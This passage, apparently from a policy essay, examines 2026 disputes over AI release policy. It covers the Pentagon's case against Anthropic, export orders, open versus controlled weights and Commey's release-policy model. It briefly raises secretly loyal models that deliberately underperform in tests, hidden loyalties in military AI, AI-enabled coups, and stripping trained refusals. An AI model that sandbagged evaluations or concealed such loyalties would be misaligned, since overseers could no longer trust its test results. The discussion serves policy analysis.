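Even that protection is uncertain. After the August ruling, a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under the other law. The majority found the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson,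 who had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

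The courts moved more slowly than the department. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. It ruled more than three weeks after the removal deadline. A court this cautious when the only visible harm is financial might be at least as cautious when a government says that the AI itself is winning the war.

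Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. If the department took its demands to either competitor, that company's employees would be among the people who would have to refuse to do the work, which is a much bigger step than signing a brief.

### The June memorandum and the June order

On 5 June 2026 the White House turned much of the department's position into policy for all national-security agencies. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions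 for up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the lawyers Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) read this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Part of the policy is easy to defend, because a rescue crew should not lose its navigation system mid-flight when a supplier changes its mind. But a provider that discovers an abuse after signing a contract can do little to stop it except disable the system, and the memorandum aims to remove that power in every case.

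The memorandum also limits the government by forbidding unlawful surveillance and holding commanders responsible for following the law. However, under a standard clause at the end, nobody can enforce the memorandum against the government in court. A person whom an agency had illegally watched would first have to find out about the surveillance and then rely on other laws. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum as paying lip service to civil liberties.

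A week later, the government showed its own power to withdraw a model. A Commerce Department order of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it extended controls on transferring sensitive technology to using a model.

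Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). An unpublished letter falls well short of that standard. The government may have had a sound reason to act quickly, because it had just learned of a way past the model's safeguards. But customers in other countries could not read the decision or vote against it.

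A hospital in Lyon that used Fable 5 to check its software would have lost access to the model on a Friday night. The order could not have taken away an open-weight model running on the hospital's own machines. This is a strong argument for open weights, and it requires much less than the claim that they could prevent a coup, because the hospital needs only a model good enough for its work.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

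Fable 5's customers knew what they had lost, but the public may not know what a model can do if its developer only uses it internally. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

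An internal-only policy would prevent customers from misusing a dangerous model, but it would also create the exclusive access that worries Forethought. Outsiders could not use the model to defend themselves. Customers and researchers also could not check the company's description against the model's behaviour, as they can when a company sells access, so they would depend on what the company reports or lets somebody inspect. Forethought wrote in 2025 that companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do. It added that a secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly in tests, so even an honest report of the results might mislead.

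Outsiders can scrutinize a model without a public launch. Forethought wants companies to share dangerous capabilities with several independent bodies, such as auditors, government testing institutes and legislators from every major party. It would have them release AI that is good at strategy and general office work more widely, because many people would benefit and few could do catastrophic harm with it. It would restrict military capabilities to government use, overseen by more than one body. This works only if the outsiders can test the same version the executives use and no executive can cut off their access when they find a problem.

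### Whether open weights can restrain the powerful

Supporters of open release offer a simpler remedy. If anyone can download a strong model, no company or government has a monopoly on strong AI. This restrains the powerful only if the open model is close to the best closed one, challengers have the hardware to run it, and they can use it to limit what the powerful can do.

People planning to seize power from inside a laboratory would use its best internal model, which could be further ahead of open models than the products on sale are. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind those products in December 2026. If the laboratory has its internal model for six months before launching it, and open developers need another three months to match it, the gap is nine months. If AI then doubled the speed of the laboratory's research, those nine months would contain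 eighteen months' worth of progress at the old rate. Keeping models internal could widen the gap further, because open developers could no longer train on the models' answers.

Challengers with an equally capable model would still have less power than a company or government that can run many more copies of it. A newspaper or opposition party could perhaps rent the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. A company with 640,000 similar chips could run 10,000 times as many copies. Forethought estimates that leading companies could run millions of copies of human-level AI by 2030, if such systems are as efficient as the human brain. Challengers who rent their chips also depend on cloud companies, which a government can threaten, as one threatened Anthropic.

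A good model would help the challengers more against some ways of taking power than others. The table gives rough judgements for the routes Forethought describes.

| Route to power | What outsiders could do with a capable open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Propaganda and political strategy | Plan their own campaigns and expose false claims, if their model is nearly as good |
| Selective law enforcement and surveillance | Examine public records, prepare lawsuits and protect their own communications |
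| Hacking military systems | Find flaws early in code they can see, though only the military can install fixes |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Study how to detect such loyalties, but not inspect a model they cannot obtain |
| Secretly building a private army | Look for unusual purchases and construction |
| Robots that openly obey one leader | Almost nothing once the army has deployed them |

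Open weights help most against gradual abuse, while newspapers can still publish, courts can still rule and governments can still lose elections. A copy of a language model does little to help people without troops of their own resist a sudden seizure of power by force.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders search it for a hidden loyalty, which is an advantage over a closed model. But Forethought thinks auditors also need the training data and ideally the training code, which most open-weight developers don't release. Outsiders also can't use the published weights to check a different model that the same company uses internally.

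In their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*, David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that open AI does not by itself spread power, because a few large companies still control the computing, data and development tools needed to build AI and offer it at scale. A small firm can modify its copy of Llama, for example, but Meta decides whether to publish a successor. Openness can even strengthen the large companies, because when outsiders build on their free tools, the companies can easily bring the improvements into their own products.

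In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish several things people mean by "democratising" AI, including letting more people use it, letting more people help build it, sharing its profits and giving more people a say in how it is governed. Open weights let more people use and adapt a model, but the profits and main decisions may still stay with a few companies. Even the decision to publish a model can be made by one company without consulting anyone.

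This distinction helps explain why both sides can find support in the events of 2026. The hospital in Lyon needs to be able to use a model after a foreign government objects, and open weights make that possible. People who fear a coup need a say over what the most powerful companies and armies do with AI. Widder and her co-authors' doubts are strongest on this second need, because downloading a model doesn't give anyone that say.

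### What release gives a government

A developer that publishes its weights to prevent a concentration of power also gives up its ability to refuse the state. A government can download the same weights as its critics, and no company can then see its requests or refuse them. If the licence forbade mass surveillance, the developer could only sue. The June memorandum already tells American agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products.

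Open weights would help some governments more than others. The United States had other suppliers and could punish a company that refused, so open access to a model like Claude would have added little to what it could do. A poorer authoritarian state may have no way to threaten a foreign provider that closes its accounts, or to build a comparable model itself. Open weights could give such a state a capability it could not otherwise get.

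Repression may also require a less capable model than resistance does. A secret police force that wants to sort millions of private messages by political opinion could probably use a model well behind the best, since it already has the messages, the computers and the power to make arrests. Its opponents may need a model close to the best to protect their own systems from the state's hackers. But the police may already have a tool that sorts messages well enough, in which case publishing a better model mainly helps their opponents. Anyone who claims that a release will favour citizens over the state has to identify a capability that the state already has and the citizens lack.

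A company's refusal can still matter when other suppliers are willing, as the resignations of 1973 did. Because the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic and Anthropic said no, a public court record now shows what the department wanted and how it tried to get it, even though the refusal did not stop it from looking elsewhere. If the department had been able to download the weights, it would not have had to ask.

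## Controlled access, staged release and open release compared

How a developer releases its model determines whether people have to ask the developer before using it. Commey compares four release policies, which the table lists from most to least restrictive.

| Policy | Who holds the weights | Who can refuse a use | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | The developer and any cloud company that runs the model for it | The developer, its cloud companies and governments with power over them | A theft of the weights, or attacks that excluded defenders would have stopped |
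| Defender-first window, then release | The developer, sometimes with selected defenders, and later anyone | The developer until the release, then each holder for its own copy | The release, once it happens |
| Open weights with safeguards | Anyone who downloads them | Each holder for its own copy, helped by trained refusals until somebody removes them | The release |
| Open weights with few safeguards | Anyone who downloads them | Each holder for its own copy | The release of a model that accepts most harmful requests from the start |

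A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but it can't take them back after releasing them. That is a good reason to start with controlled access when nobody knows how dangerous the model is, provided somebody uses the time to study the risks.

In 2022, Toby Shevlane described controlled access as "structured access", in which the developer mediates every use of the model. The developer might sell the public filtered access or admit only a few vetted laboratories. Either way, it can change the terms when it learns something new.

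In a defender-first window, the selected defenders may use the model on the developer's servers or receive copies. Copies let them keep their evidence private, but a single leak ends the window for everyone. Commey advises developers to tie the release to milestones, such as tested fixes and protected systems, and to review the decision if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model or the promised fixes don't arrive. Project Glasswing began as a window of this kind but led to a hosted product rather than a release of weights. Two months after giving its partners Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling access to Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters.

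The same people hold the weights under both open policies. The policies differ in what someone gets by downloading the file and using it unchanged. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove any safeguards, so they gain equally from both policies.

### How quick adversaries must be for release to win

In a simple version of his model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey calculates how quickly adversaries must find a substitute before release becomes better than controlled access.

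Let G be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from today, with later harm discounted at a rate of ρ. Under release they do all of it. Under controlled access they must first find a substitute, at a rate of λS per year, which reduces the expected total to G · λS/(λS + ρ). Let N be the net value of everything else that release changes. It includes the gains to defenders and other users, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. The advantage of release over control is then:

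N − G + G · λS/(λS + ρ)

If adversaries had no other route, λS would be zero and release would cause a net loss of G − N. Dividing that loss by G gives θ. Release and control come out equal when λS/(λS + ρ) is the same as θ, which happens at this rate:

λS* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

Suppose adversaries would do 10 units of harm, and the other effects of release are worth 4 units. Release would cause a net loss of 6 units if adversaries had no other route, so θ is 0.6. With ρ at 0.35, the threshold is 0.525 per year. Release is therefore better than control only if adversaries would find a substitute within about 1.9 years on average.

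The answer is sensitive to θ. If the other effects were worth 2 units, θ would be 0.8, and adversaries would have to find a substitute within about nine months for release to be the better choice. If they were worth 8, release would be better even if adversaries took 11 years to find one.

Sometimes no threshold exists. When N is zero or negative, release is the worse choice however quick the adversaries are, because its other effects bring no net benefit to offset the harm. This could easily be true of a model that taught novices to make a pathogen, since the novices alone might do more damage than defenders could prevent. When N is larger than G, release is the better choice even if adversaries could never have got the model any other way. An example would be a small model that is useful to thousands of businesses but little help to a spy.

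If adversaries wait five months on average, roughly how far open models lag at hacking, release is the better choice if its other effects are worth more than about 13% of the harm adversaries would do. This test looks easier to pass than it is, because the formula treats N, the value of those other effects, as fixed while λS changes. If the wait is short because a foreign laboratory will soon publish an equal model, everyone else will get that model too, and N will be closer to zero.

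The threshold also depends on how well defenders use what they receive. Commey shows that when release reaches many more defenders than control does, making those defenders more productive lowers the threshold. A government therefore strengthens the case for release when it pays for repairs to open-source software. Better security at a laboratory weakens that case because it slows down thieves.

### Commey's simulation

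The threshold compares only two policies at a time, so Commey ran a simulation to rank all four. It assumes that harm grows disproportionately as the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities widens. He scored the policies with his baseline numbers and then with 2,048 other combinations of values for thirteen inputs, such as how fast adversaries find substitutes and how much safeguards deter misuse.

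| Policy | Baseline score | Share of the 2,048 settings it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Higher scores are better, and all four are negative because the expected harm outweighs the expected benefits. The window scores barely higher than immediate release with safeguards. The best window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped the window at two years and warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation.

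Commey's ranking of the policies depends heavily on the benefits he assumes for each. He assigns open weights with safeguards 0.34 a year for benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, and controlled access only 0.08. Discounted over time, the difference comes to 0.74, more than twice the 0.35 by which open weights with safeguards lead controlled access in the baseline. If every policy brought the same benefits of this kind, controlled access would rank first in the baseline. The baseline is therefore not evidence for release if the only goal is to prevent attacks.

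The baseline also favours control by assuming that a controlled system causes no lasting loss, such as from theft of the model or a government takeover of the provider. If such losses came to about 0.4, immediate release with safeguards would again score as well as control, even without its other benefits. Commey's main set of ranges allows for losses of up to 0.65. Nobody has measured these losses, and the danger of a few people using a private model to take power is especially hard to quantify.

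Commey also divided each input's range into quarters and counted how often each policy won. The results for controlled access show which disagreements matter most.

| Input | Controlled access wins in the lowest quarter | Controlled access wins in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
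| Other benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Lasting losses from a controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Of the four factors, opportunistic misuse has the strongest effect, while the speed of adversaries and lasting losses from control have the weakest. When there is very little opportunistic misuse, safeguards have little to deter, and open weights with few safeguards can do best. Open weights with safeguards do best at moderate levels of misuse, and the window does best at higher levels. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

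A 43.6% share means that safeguarded release scored highest in 43.6% of the settings Commey tried. These shares are not probabilities, because he spread the settings evenly across ranges he chose, and nobody has shown that each setting is equally likely to describe the real world. Controlled access scored highest in only 7.7% of settings when he narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3% when he widened them, almost as many as safeguarded release at 33.4%. Its share rose because the wider ranges included more cases with severe misuse and slow adversaries.

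The win count also doesn't reflect how close some wins were. The window beat the next-best policy by less than 0.01 in 118 of its 642 wins, while the typical margin across all settings was 0.227. Many of those near-ties were between a window of a few days and immediate release, which are almost the same policy.

Commey also varied how long each group takes to put published weights to use, leaving the other baseline numbers unchanged. Immediate release with safeguards beat the window only if defenders put the weights to use faster than sophisticated adversaries did. Repairs under Project Glasswing have been slow, and open-source maintainers with hundreds of unread reports are unlikely to be that fast without help.

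### What the companies want and what they sell

The developer chooses among these policies but bears little of the harm they cause. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access earns money from restricting access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights may win customers for its other products, or undercut a rival's, while strangers lose money to the resulting fraud. Companies may therefore prefer policies that are more closed or more open than is best for the public.

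This argument became a public dispute in July 2026. After Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, American news outlets reported that the Trump administration might restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and groups published a letter opposing such restrictions. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, promoted the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

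Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It also says open weights lower costs and free customers from depending on one supplier.

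The letter's security argument makes a weaker case for open release than its signatories want. If defenders need equally capable models, a developer could meet much of that need by offering verified users hosted access or defenders early access, though neither would reach defenders that providers don't think to select. The letter's argument about dependence is stronger, because customers of Fable 5 had experienced the problem a month earlier.

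Most of the signatories would also profit from open models. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider adoption could increase Nvidia's chip sales. None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Cloud companies can earn money by hosting models that others paid to train.

OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, did not sign the letter at first but did so within days. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August. OpenAI's and Google's signatures don't fit a simple division between companies that profit from openness and companies that profit from secrecy. OpenAI, for example, sells its best models as a hosted service and has published the weights of less capable ones.

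David Sacks opposes regulation more strongly than the letter does. He co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and also invests in AI, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks argues that American approval rules would slow only American companies, because "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". He accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

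In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks compares Anthropic's Mythos to a cyber weapon and says he is open to evidence of real problems. But he distrusts even voluntary testing. He warns that voluntary standards could become law, and that regulators might then demand the same safety measures from open and closed models despite their differences (Benzinga, 2026).

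Anthropic became the best-known company not to sign the letter. In a statement on the company's website in late July, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

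Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Publication makes no difference to that danger, since a government could train such a model secretly for its own army. Misuse by criminals and terrorists comes second for him, and there he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones. He proposes three measures:

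- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should deter companies from copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their answers.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release.

Anthropic has an interest in all three. It sells hosted access to closed models, and Chinese developers with fewer chips and no access to its models' answers would be weaker competitors. Mandatory tests could also be harder for open models to pass, as Sacks fears. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports the charge from Sacks and others that such rules would protect the largest companies. But Anthropic would have to pass the same tests. In June it proposed letting the government block releases that fail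 independent tests, with penalties linked to a company's worldwide revenue.

Sacks is right that one test could affect open and closed models differently. A closed model can pass with help from its provider's filters, while a tester should assume that people will remove an open model's trained refusals. This would not make the test unfair, because it follows from a real difference in what the public receives. It would be unfair to fail an open model for an ability that people could already get from older open models, or to treat a provider's filters as unbreakable.

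Amodei also rejects the letter's view that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and cites biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants testing to settle such questions, but it can do so only in part. Before release, a laboratory can measure how well a model designs an attack, but not how many people will attempt one or how fast hospitals will install fixes.

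Z.ai and Moonshot AI also gain commercially from publishing their weights. Both sell hosted access to the same models, so the free copies serve as advertising. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) likens the Chinese strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, with developers giving away the model, selling products around it and profiting from customers' dependence. This commercial motive is compatible with Z.ai's stated aim of equipping smaller security teams, because a hospital can benefit from a free model even if its developer published it for profit.

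Neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories want a ban, so they are closer on that question than the July dispute suggested. They disagree about whether anyone should have the power to refuse a release after a bad test result. One commentator in Tech Policy Press agreed with the signatories that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argued that open models should be subject to the same duty to reduce risks as closed ones.

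### What governments can enforce

A rule about open weights works only on people who can be found and punished. The main proposals and laws differ widely in whom they reach.

| Proposal or rule | Whom it can bind | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Developers who adopt the standard, or whose governments impose it | Public release of models that fail a risk assessment | Leaks by approved researchers, or releases by other developers |
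| US monitoring, as proposed in 2024 | Nobody | Nothing directly, though it can give early warning | Any release |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer models in the EU | Supply of a model that breaks the rules within the EU | Use of existing copies, or releases elsewhere |
| China's draft export controls | Developers in China | Transfers of restricted technology abroad without a licence | Use of weights that are already public |
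| US chip controls | Companies that make or sell the chips | Some training of future models | Publication of a trained model |

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiered release in *Beyond the Binary*. Developers would assess each model against shared standards, and most models could still be open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit approved users. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a closed environment without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

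Verified downloads reduce the number of holders, which helps against harms that a single holder could cause. But every approved researcher becomes a holder and could leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA 1. The think tank itself doubts the value of legal terms alone, because people allegedly adapted Meta's models for the Chinese military even though the licence prohibited it.

Tiered release also needs someone to set and enforce the thresholds, because a voluntary standard mostly restrains developers who were already inclined to be careful. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous uses before publishing it in 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

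The United States has considered restrictions but has mostly encouraged open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict them for the time being. It recommended collecting evidence about their risks and preparing to act if the evidence changed. This advice was reasonable when open models were much weaker, but a government that follows it has to act on evidence from closed models, before an open model becomes as capable.

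President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported open-weight models, and the White House's later review scheme did not cover them. A law requiring a licence to publish weights might face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises lawmakers to include First Amendment protections anyway.

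American export controls have focused on closed models. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 restricted exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published ones, and the Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also applied to closed models. Both measures restricted models whose developers could still refuse misuse, but not open models, whose developers could not. Part of the reason is practical, since a company can close accounts when ordered to, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a published file.

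The EU AI Act covers both open and closed models. It exempts developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rules and order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

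A fine under the EU AI Act is a real threat to a company with European customers, but it means little to a foreign laboratory that uploads model weights and sells nothing in Europe. The Act's voluntary code of practice emphasises safeguards and documentation before release, because developers can hardly monitor open models afterwards.

China's rules treat hosted services and weights separately. Since 2023, companies that offer AI to the Chinese public have had to meet content, privacy and labelling requirements, and some must pass a security assessment. Commey notes that these rules give the government no power over copies abroad. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology. It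 would exempt access through websites, apps and APIs, as well as any technology that is already public.

The Chinese draft therefore restricts new holders of model weights abroad but not new users, whereas the American order of June restricted users. China's approach has a clear security rationale, because a Chinese provider can still refuse a foreign user's requests but can't refuse those of someone abroad who holds the weights. It would also keep foreign customers dependent on Chinese servers, which suits Beijing for reasons other than security.

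The draft promises simpler licences for open-source exports and doesn't amount to a ban on open release. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the public consultation was still open. Webster (2026) had argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The draft lets officials refuse a particular release without settling that balance for all models.

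### Why one country's refusal does not bind another's developers

A government can punish companies within its borders and those that want to do business there. The United States can forbid an American company to publish a model, but it cannot stop Moonshot, which trains its models in Beijing, from publishing a similar one.

Banning only American releases would do little to slow attackers. If Amazon had been unable to publish Ergo, the best American open-weight model, attackers would still have had the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

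Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models could weaken security, because hospitals would obey the ban while criminals ignored it. In Commey's terms, defenders would find substitutes more slowly, and adversaries would find them as quickly as before. A ban might still be worthwhile for a few sensitive systems, because a Chinese model could contain hidden instructions. A government can address that risk through its own purchasing rules, without preventing a small firm from using GLM-5.2 to read its attack logs.

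The United States has more influence over the companies that distribute and run models. It could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take down a model's weights, or forbid American cloud companies to host the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act. For a model as large as Kimi K3, a refusal to host it would stop many small users from running it, but not a state agency or anyone who could pay a foreign host.

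Chip controls work earlier, by making future models harder to train. Amodei considers them the most efficient way to stay ahead of China. Commey agrees that they may slow the training of future substitutes, but they cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and observes that developers have responded by making their models more efficient. Schiffer's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (2026) argues that export controls can gain time but cannot contain abilities that open releases spread.

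DeepSeek's success doesn't show that export controls on chips failed, because Chinese models might have been further behind without them. But the controls are a poor way to deal with any particular release. If officials learn only a month beforehand that a dangerous model will be made public, restricting chips won't help.

The Chinese government could stop such a release, and might do so to protect the rest of the world from a dangerous model or to keep a useful one from its rivals. Its commerce ministry said the October controls were partly meant to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

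Rules that bind developers everywhere would need an agreement between governments. Amodei says mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might accept limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would be in danger too. The United States and China took a small step in September 2026 by setting up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, though neither gives one government a veto over the other's releases. An agreement on biological weapons would probably be easier to reach than one on hacking, because the two governments hack each other but neither could be sure that an engineered virus wouldn't spread to its own people.
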